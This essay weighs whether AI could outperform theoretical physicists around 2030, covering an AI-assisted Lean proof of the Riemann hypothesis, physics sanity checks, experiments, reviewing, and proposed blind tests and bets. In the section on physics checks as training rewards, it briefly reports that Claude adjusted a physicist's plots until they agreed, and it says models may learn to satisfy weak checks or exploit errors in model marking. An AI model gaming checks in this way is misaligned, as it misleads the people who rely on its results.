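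The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe from tampering because other people had written it before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement, and that Sutherland found the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function, but not every generalisation of the hypothesis.

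By coincidence, a rival proof became public on the same day, in a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. A computer had certified 17 million lines of the other proof in a day, but experts needed much longer to check Masullo's draft and were still working through it when *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) described both proofs.

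People have also made progress in understanding Alpöge's proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines. Two long expositions in ordinary mathematical language have also appeared, but AI wrote much of them and nobody has independently reviewed them in full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that no journal had yet published a complete readable proof and that the Clay institute had not decided about the prize.

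The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. But Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him, so the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Williams also says the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Theoretical physics is close to both, but physicists usually have to check their results in other ways.

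### What physicists check instead

Physicists rely on weaker tests. They check the units, see whether the result respects the symmetries of the problem, and compare it with known answers in limiting cases. They also repeat the calculation by an independent numerical method and, where possible, compare the result with data.

Imagine two carts on a frictionless track, joined by a light spring of stiffness k. If someone pulls the carts apart and lets go, they move back and forth with period T. Their masses are m₁ and m₂, and ω = 2π/T. Here are three possible formulas for ω:

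A: ω² = k/(m₁ + m₂)

B: ω² = k√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂²)

C: ω² = k(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

| Check | Correct result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1/seconds² | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Symmetry: swap the carts | No change | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Limiting case: cart 2 is extremely heavy and acts like a wall | ω² = k/m₁ | Fails (gives 0) | Passes | Passes |
| Special case: both carts have mass m | ω² = 2k/m | Fails (0.5k/m) | Fails (1.41k/m) | Passes |
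| Simulation: 1 kg and 2 kg carts, k = 6 newtons per metre | T = 2.09 s | Fails (4.44 s) | Fails (2.43 s) | Passes |

In the special case, the midpoint of the spring stays still, so each cart is attached to half a spring, which is twice as stiff as the whole spring. The simulation applies F = ma to each cart in very small time steps.

Formula B is the dangerous one, because it passes the three quickest checks and is still wrong. Infinitely many other formulas pass them too. For any positive number p,

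ω² = k(1/m₁ᵖ + 1/m₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

has the right units, the right symmetry and the right limit. Only p = 1, which is formula C, is correct.

Even formula C may disagree with an experiment, because a real spring has mass, which makes the carts oscillate more slowly. The simulation would not show this if it also left out the spring's mass, but a measurement could. This is why physicists want data even after two calculations agree.

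### Physics checks as training rewards

If a developer rewarded a model only for correct units, symmetry and limits, formula B would score as highly as formula C. The model might learn to satisfy the checks without getting the physics right, much as Claude adjusted Schwartz's plots until they agreed. Checking proofs in Lean doesn't have this weakness, because a proof passes only if it proves the stated theorem.

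Numerical checks make much better rewards. Software could pick a hundred random pairs of masses, simulate the carts and compare the periods with the model's formula. Formula B would fail for nearly all of them. The same approach works for an integral that a computer can evaluate numerically, or for an amplitude that has to match known results at lower loops. Developers can keep training models on calculations without waiting for physicists to formalise their subject. David Tong, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, said in autumn 2026 that it was now obvious to turn to an LLM for calculations, which it had not been three months earlier (Mint).

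Rewards of this kind also guided ALBERT's search for theories, though only among those that its grammar could express. There may be no way to compute a reward for a new approximation or for a judgement that a result matters. In those cases, developers can ask another model to mark the work. Ding and colleagues put formal verifiers at the top of their ranking of checks, and human judgement and model opinion near the bottom. They mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from its flawed ones. Astra's corrections to the TheoPhysEval answers suggest that newer models mark better, but a model trained on another model's marks may learn to exploit errors in the marking.

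Computers could check more proofs in physics if more of the field were formalised. The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith started a library for high-energy physics in the proof language Lean in 2024. In 2026 he reported that he had found an error in a widely cited 2006 paper, on theories with a second Higgs field, by formalising it. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof is far more ambitious than this work.

The work of formalizing proofs has been a serious obstacle. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes earlier projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. It defines the "de Bruijn factor" as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. For Yang-Mills, a million lines of code for 1,147 pages is about 870 lines per page, or a factor of roughly 20 if a page has 45 lines. AI can now write most of that code, so length matters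 less.

Stating the right theorem remains difficult. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before Alpöge's proof, but they still disagree about how to state the Yang-Mills problem, and no proof-checking kernel can settle Woit's objection to OpenAI's version. Many physicists also calculate with quantum field theories that nobody has defined rigorously. Anyone formalising such a derivation must first decide what the symbols mean, which may itself be a research problem.

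### Waiting for experiments

Many physicists think the need for experiments protects their subject from being upended by AI, as mathematics has been. Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller (2026) set out this argument in the *New York Times* article *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* Theorists propose competing, often contradictory ideas that all fit the known results, and neither people nor AI can find out which are true without new observations.

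New observations come slowly. Smidt (2026) notes in *Physics Is Different* that accelerators and telescopes often take decades to design and build, while AI changes within months. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Kaplan's remark that AI will be building the colliders in ten years does not help with a forecast for 2030.

Existing data can sometimes decide between theories. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's theory when Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. An AI could in principle make a similar advance with measurements physicists already have.

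But an AI that proposed theories in bulk would also find many false matches. Suppose it had 1,000 wrong theories, each predicting an anomaly in a different place in the data. A 3σ anomaly is one that chance would produce about 0.3% of the time, so about three of the theories would match one by luck. Smidt explains that physicists require 5σ, or 99.99994% confidence, before they announce a discovery. At that level, the expected number of false matches falls to about 0.0006. Few anomalies in existing data are that strong, so testing most of the proposed theories would still require new experiments.

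The best reply to the objection is that human theorists have to wait for data too. Suppose a theory takes a physicist two years to work out and the instrument that tests it takes another twenty years to build. If an AI works out the theory in a week, the whole process still takes twenty years instead of twenty-two, but the AI has done the theorist's part about a hundred times faster. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon settle the great questions of physics, but it gives little reason to think that people will remain better at theory.

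Experiments give some theorists a longer-lasting advantage over AI, especially those who work closely with experimenters. In materials science, for example, two techniques rarely measure exactly the same thing, and each has its own errors. Smidt writes that you can't understand a dataset without knowing how people made it, and that the necessary context often exists only in lab notebooks or custom scripts. A theorist who visits the lab can learn that a strange signal appeared after someone changed a sample holder. An agent trained on published papers would lack this information and might invent a theory to explain the signal.

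Such a theorist can also influence which measurement experimenters make next. Time on large instruments is scarce, and experimenters may give it to a person whose judgement they trust before they give it to a machine. Smidt says AI that plans or runs experiments always seems five or ten years away, partly because laboratories would need expensive changes to use it.

This advantage depends more on access than on ability. A research group could give an agent its notebooks, scripts and messages, and ask it to suggest the next measurement. Smidt's essay is also mainly about specialised machine-learning tools, so it offers little evidence of how well a general-purpose agent of late 2026 would use such records. But few groups keep complete records, and an agent may need years of working with an experiment to learn what an experienced collaborator knows. For these theorists, even the project reading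 could take longer to come true than in amplitudes or string theory.

Slow experiments also make it harder to train a model's taste, meaning its sense of which theories are promising. A proof checker can give a model thousands of rewards in a day. If each laboratory test took a week, one laboratory would need about 1,900 years to produce 100,000 rewards, and a thousand laboratories would need nearly two years. Experiments with colliders and space telescopes take far longer. Developers will therefore have to train taste mostly on simulations, old data and human opinion.

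### Too many papers to read

Without a proof or an experiment, other physicists have to judge the work, and they have limited time. The 30% rise in high-energy theory papers in 2026 has already made their job harder. If total reading time stayed the same, each paper would get about 23% less. Four more years of growth at 30% would nearly triple the number of papers, whereas growth at the earlier record rate of 8% would raise it by 36%.

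Understanding AI reports that nobody knows how many of the new papers are good, because nobody has time to read them all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares them to an endless buffet, where even the best food is useless to someone who can't digest more. Juan Maldacena also finds the volume hard to process, but he welcomes it and expects physicists to learn to cope.

The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo said that even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts for OpenAI's October release was overwhelming. Mathematicians could at least start with the results that had a Lean proof. Physicists have no comparable way to sort most of their papers.

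AI can do some of the reviewing, as Astra does with Andreas Karch's old papers. A person still has to decide whether each objection is right, and a sound calculation may still not be worth reading. AI might also weaken the habits that review depends on. Mint describes an analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, which linked AI use to more publications and citations for individual scientists. It also linked AI use to a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics studied and of 22% in scientists' engagement with each other's work. Most of those papers predate agents that can carry out a whole project, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effects of current AI.

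Some physicists already choose what to read by reputation. Aron Wall of Syracuse University, who consults for Anthropic, usually learns about papers when someone tells him, and assumes he doesn't need to know about the rest. If many others do the same, an excellent paper by an AI could go unread until a physicist they trust recommends it.

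## Evidence that would tell the positions apart

People who accept the same results still disagree about whether AI could outperform human physicists by around 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers, for instance, are consistent with the view that AI will calculate well and do little else. To find out who is right, physicists need results that one side expects and another doesn't.

### Three positions

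Some people expect AI to lead in all of theoretical physics by about 2030. Kaplan is the best known of them. Physics World reports that Schwartz, who may expect this to happen later, made a similar case to young physicists who had come for career advice. On this view, AI learned to calculate better than specialists within about two years, and taste is another skill that people acquire through practice and feedback. Developers have begun to train AI in taste, and an agent that can easily try hundreds of ideas needs less of it.

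Others expect AI to do the calculating while people set the direction. Chandra and colleagues describe current agents this way, though they make no forecast. Writing on 4gravitons, Von Hippel gives a reason this division might last. He says AI can probably solve a problem if expertise from another field or better programming would be enough to solve it. But he thinks quantum gravity is different, because physicists have to choose which uncomfortable consequences to accept, and they can't settle that through technical skill.

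A third group expects progress to stall before AI can reliably complete projects on its own. They can point out that Claude's best results came where the literature had a method and the answer was easy to check. Small errors also add up, so an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete only 36% of 50-step projects. At 99.5% per step it would complete 78%, so this position depends on reliability no longer improving. Von Hippel answers such forecasts by saying that anyone who expects a limit has to argue for it.

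All three positions are compatible with the calculation reading. People who expect a stall reject the project reading, while those who expect humans to keep setting the direction reject only the research and no-human-contribution readings.

### What each position predicts

METR's trend can be used to estimate a date for the project reading. Three months of work is about 500 hours. If Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, it has to double about 3.6 times to reach 500. Agents would then complete half of three-month projects by about the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by late 2028 if it doubles every seven.

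On the research reading, Schwartz's scale puts LLMs at the level of a student finishing a PhD in March 2027. Students at that stage choose their own direction, so if he is right, agents should be proposing respectable questions by the end of that year. Physicists also need time to find out whether a new idea is useful, so agents must have produced the ideas by about the end of 2028 for physicists to judge by the end of 2030 whether AI leads.

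Nobody who holds these positions seems to have published thresholds, so the ones below are estimates of what each side ought to expect.

| By the end of | AI leads in all research | AI calculates, humans direct | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Agents complete about half of assigned three-month projects without expert help. Physicists rate the questions agents choose about as highly as a postdoc's. | Agents complete about half of assigned three-month projects. Physicists find most of the questions agents choose dull. | Agents complete fewer than a quarter of these projects, nearly all with a published method and an easy check. |
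| 2028 | Blind judges rank agents' papers level with those of strong groups, even when the agents chose the questions. | Agents match strong groups on assigned questions but clearly lose on questions they choose. | The completion rate has hardly moved since 2027, despite higher benchmark scores and larger budgets. |
| 2030 | Judges prefer agents' work to that of leading theorists, and other physicists build on ideas agents had in 2028. | Agents with a good physicist still beat agents alone. Nearly all the ideas that others build on came from people. | Experts still find serious errors in many unsupervised projects and have to check every one. |

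The first two columns agree about assigned projects in 2027 but differ about the questions agents choose, so a test that only assigns questions can't distinguish between them.

### Blind ranking on equal terms

Suppose a panel of theorists sets 30 questions, each suitable for three months' work by a small group. Three teams work separately on every question. One consists of agents alone, one of physicists who may use ordinary software but no LLMs, and one of physicists with agents. Each team may spend up to $100,000 per question, including salaries. Three specialists who don't know which team wrote which paper then rank the three papers on each question. The 90 papers would cost at most $9 million, which is less than von Hippel's $15 million price for solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

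The organisers have to cap and publish the budgets because higher spending improves the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. The more computing power the system used per paper, the higher an automated reviewer rated the paper.

If agents and physicists were equally good, agents would win 21 or more of the 30 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so 21 wins would be good evidence that agents lead. A test of this size can detect a large lead but would usually miss a small one. Agents with a true win rate of 75% would reach 21 wins about four times in five, while agents with a true win rate of 60% would do so less than one time in five.

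Each paper needs several judges because reviewers often disagree. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted.

*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports a small version of such a test. Ten experts rated five papers by an AI system and 15 by people, all on diagnosing an eye disease from images. The organisers removed the human papers' original fonts, templates and layouts. But they had picked human papers that were already highly cited, so some experts may have recognised them. A physics test should avoid this problem by having every team write a new paper.

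Judges might also recognise AI prose and mark it down. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on this, covers a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, only a little better than guessing. Those were short excerpts, and a long physics paper contains more clues. Woit writes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that he found it obvious which large sections of Nathaniel Craig's preprint on the weak force were mostly written by Craig himself. The organisers could have one editor rewrite all the papers in the same style and ask each team to check that the physics was unchanged. They should also ask the judges to guess who wrote each paper, and report whether the guesses affected the rankings.

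LLMs could do the judging more cheaply, but their preferences don't fully match those of experts. For *PaperOrchestra* (2026), 11 AI researchers compared machine-written papers with one another and with human-written ones. Their overall preferences correlated fairly well with GPT-5's (about 0.65), but the LLM judges tended to favor rigid formatting, while the researchers preferred papers that were dense with facts and flowed well.

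LLMs are more useful for finding errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 49% of papers. AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but were wrong more often. An LLM could therefore draw up a list of possible errors for the judges to check.

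A weak human team is probably the biggest threat to the ranking's validity. Leading theorists are unlikely to spend three months on someone else's question, and physicists used to working with agents may do badly without them. If the volunteers are mostly students, a win for the agents would be little evidence that they could outperform physicists like Witten.

### Questions registered in advance

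A test of taste has to let the agents choose the questions. On an agreed day, outside monitors would give several publicly available agents the same short prompt, access to the literature and a fixed budget. Each agent would submit 20 questions with its reasons for choosing them, and a group of postdocs and a group of leading theorists would do the same. Before any work started, physicists would rate all the questions for importance without knowing who proposed them. The agents and both groups would then have a year to answer their own questions, and the monitors would publish every attempt, including the failures.

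Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that one researcher has already tried something like this informally, having ChatGPT and Claude suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose a topic and write a draft together. The models finished within hours, but people needed weeks to check the draft. A single draft can't show how often such attempts would produce work worth weeks of checking.

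Reporting every attempt matters because even a poor system has some striking successes. If 2% of an agent's attempts produce an impressive paper, 200 attempts will produce about four, and the chance of at least one is 98%. A company that published only those four would appear to have built an excellent physicist.

To improve AI agents, Fleming and colleagues want theorists to pool records of how the agents work on problems, including prompts, code, failures and human corrections. These records would also show how many attempts each success took.

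Registration doesn't rule out hidden human help. A company could work on hundreds of questions in private and have its agent "choose" the ones it had already answered, so the monitors should write the prompt, run the agents themselves and use models that were public before the test began. The importance ratings can also mislead, since judges may prefer fashionable questions. The organisers should keep the early ratings and have the questions rated again once the answers are known.

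### Taking the physicist away

The no-human-contribution reading needs a different test. Organisers could take 20 physicists who are working with agents and duplicate all their project files halfway through. Each physicist would keep working with agents on one copy, while agents would work alone on the other, with the physicist's pay spent on extra computing time. Two months later, specialists would compare the results without knowing which copy each came from.

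The timing of the split largely determines what the test measures. If Craig had been removed from his project after suggesting a strategy, Astra would still have had most of his direction, but would have lacked the tests that he and his colleagues later proposed for the method. The organisers should therefore split some projects before anyone has chosen a question, others when there is a question but no method, and others when only the checking remains.

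Splitting a project halfway through would probably make the agents look better than they are, because the physicist's notes and abandoned attempts stay in the files and give them hidden human help. It could also make them look worse if their software stops to wait for approval that never comes. The organisers can fix the second problem by running the agents on a few practice projects first.

The relevant evidence is how the win rate of the teams that keep their physicist changes over time. A win for them in a single year would not refute the research reading. If they win 18 of 20 comparisons in 2027 and 11 in 2030, human direction is losing its value. If they still win 18 in 2030, the people who expect humans to set the direction are probably right.

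### What other physicists use two years later

Judges who read a new paper can only guess whether it will lead to further work. A follow-up could check two years later which papers from the first two tests other physicists had used. Readers would count a use only if a later paper relied on a formula, method or concept from the original, and not if it only mentioned the original in its introduction. They would exclude later papers by the original teams and by employees of the company that built the agent.

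Curiosity about AI could make such counts misleading. Physicists may discuss a mediocre result at length because a machine produced it, so the organisers should hide who wrote the papers for as long as journals allow. Agents that write papers may also cite other agents' work that no physicist has read. Counting how many separate research groups used a result would reduce this problem. Two years is also too short for the deepest ideas, such as those in Weinberg's 1967 paper, which would have failed this test.

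### How far one result should move an opinion

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that a physicist gives the research reading, R, a 30% chance of coming true by 2030. Let E be the event that judges in 2028 rank agents' papers on their own questions level with those of strong groups. The physicist thinks E has a probability of 0.8 if R will come true and 0.3 if it won't. If E happens, the new probability of R is

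P(R|E) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.45 ≈ 53%

If the judges carry out the ranking and E doesn't happen, it is

P(R|not E) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06/0.55 ≈ 11%

These inputs are illustrative, but they show that even a good test may leave the question open. After a success, the physicist would give the research reading only slightly better than even odds. If nobody runs the test, that doesn't count as a failure, and the physicist should stay at about 30%.

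A flawed test provides weaker evidence. Suppose hidden help or selective reporting leads to an announced success one time in five when E has not happened. The probability of an announced success is then 0.84 if R will come true and 0.44 if it won't, so the announcement raises the physicist's estimate of R only to 45%.

### Evidence that hardly helps

Another solved benchmark would be poor evidence because it is likely under all three positions. If its probability is 0.99 when the research reading will come true and 0.95 when it won't, then by the same calculation, seeing it raises the probability of that reading from 30% to 31%.

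More papers would also be consistent with each position, because an agent will produce many whether it leads the field or turns out incremental or unreliable work. Publication is no better as a milestone, because it was already achieved with the *Physics Letters B* paper that Hsu describes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. In machine learning, a manuscript by The AI Scientist scored above the average human acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, but an independent evaluation found that 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors, as IO+ reports.

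Endorsements and condemnations usually depend on who is speaking. Lupsasca worked for OpenAI when he praised the gluon result. Strominger, who did not work there, told the Harvard Gazette that for a moment he felt he was "working with a creative person", but added that this was "all psychological". Woit called Chandrasekaran's preprint worthless nonsense, according to Rzeczpospolita, but he would probably have disliked it whichever position is right. Finding a specific error in a result, or checking it independently and finding none, would be much better evidence.

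A single failure by an old model is weak evidence, since a newer one may succeed within months. Repeated failures are more informative. Only people who expect progress to stall predict that each year's best agents will fail the same kind of three-month project at the same rate from 2027 to 2030.

### Bets and standing challenges

Few of the public bets and challenges that resemble Kaplan's claim would test it. The most ambitious is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and chief executive at Sony AI, first proposed in 2016, according to Scientific American. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, Kitano (2021) calls for AI that can autonomously "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The AI must choose strategically what to study, keep making discoveries and explain why they matter.

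These requirements fit the research reading better than any benchmark does. But the date is twenty years too late, so failing to meet the challenge by 2030 would be almost no evidence against Kaplan. Kitano's proposed first stage is in biology, where machines would test huge numbers of hypotheses about molecules. He expects exhaustive search to make up for a lack of human intuition, as it did in chess. That is harder to imagine in string theory, where often no experiment can reject a bad hypothesis. University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024) quotes the Alan Turing Institute's version of the challenge, in which the AI's work must be "comparable, and possibly superior" to that of the best scientists, so an AI could meet it without outperforming them.

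In September 2025, Sam Altman asked David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, whether a future GPT that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deutsch said he thought it would (SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Requiring an explanation is a good idea, but the test is far too hard for comparing AI with human theorists, none of whom has solved quantum gravity. It is also unclear who would decide that an AI had passed, as the dispute over Chandrasekaran's preprint shows. Forecasters seem to agree that AGI would not guarantee a solution. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will quantum gravity be solved?* (2024), 36 of them put the chance of a solution by then at 20%.

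Prediction markets often don't measure whether AI can outperform theoretical physicists. Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* stood at 3% in December 2025. Its examples included settling the nature of dark matter and discovering magnetic monopoles. Human astronomers who used machine learning to analyse telescope data could have met its terms, while an AI with a brilliant but untested theory might not have. Another Manifold market, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, requires Nobel-worthy work in any legitimate field and stood at 86% in an old copy of its page. Traders were arguing that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might count. Its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but that isn't evidence about AI's ability in theoretical physics.

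A market's wording can also be wrong. Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously perform peer-review-quality LHC particle physics analysis* concerns data from CERN's collider, so it tests experimental rather than theoretical work. It stood at 55%, but under its rules the market "resolves NO" if an agent succeeds, so it is unclear whether 55% is the chance of success or of failure. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* quotes a general warning that prices may reflect only short-term sentiment or a contract's wording.

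Von Hippel's amplitude challenges are clearer. Those left on his list after the nine-loop result include whether a theory called N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. He has asked Anthropic to contact a scientist in the area before it attempts another, so that the company understands the problem and can verify the answer, which is a sensible rule for any challenge. But since known methods could in principle solve these problems, success would support only the project reading, and he says the nine-loop result reveals little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

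The best model for a physics bet is one made in mathematics. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, by March 2030. Under the terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and it must be able to produce such papers repeatedly. Litt is the judge. He has described the bet as a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians.

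Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a one-in-four chance of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). A sceptic's change of mind about his own bet is better evidence than most endorsements, though the bet concerns mathematics rather than physics.

The terms have already been hard to apply in one case. Litt said that one exceptional result, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, should be enough for Besiroglu to win. The proof of November 2026 may not count as autonomous, because Alpöge steered Claude early on. Litt was also unsure how to settle the bet if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. That problem would be worse in physics, because its subfields differ more.

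For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges named in advance will examine the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and decide how many came mainly from an agent that had received a single high-level goal. Because the judges assess a fixed group of papers, one selected success can't decide the result. But they have to trust what the papers' authors say about human help, and a person still supplies the goal.

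Nobody seems to have made a comparable bet on theoretical physics, but one could run as follows. During 2029, publicly available AI agents choose 20 questions and write a paper on each, with no human guidance and at most $100,000 per paper. The organisers pair each paper with one drawn at random from those written that year by leading theorists on a named list. Seven physicists, agreed on before the bet begins, compare each pair without knowing who wrote which paper. Kaplan's side wins if the physicists prefer the agents' paper in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the two sets of papers were equally good. The sceptics win if the physicists prefer the agents' paper in five or fewer pairs, and any other score is a draw.
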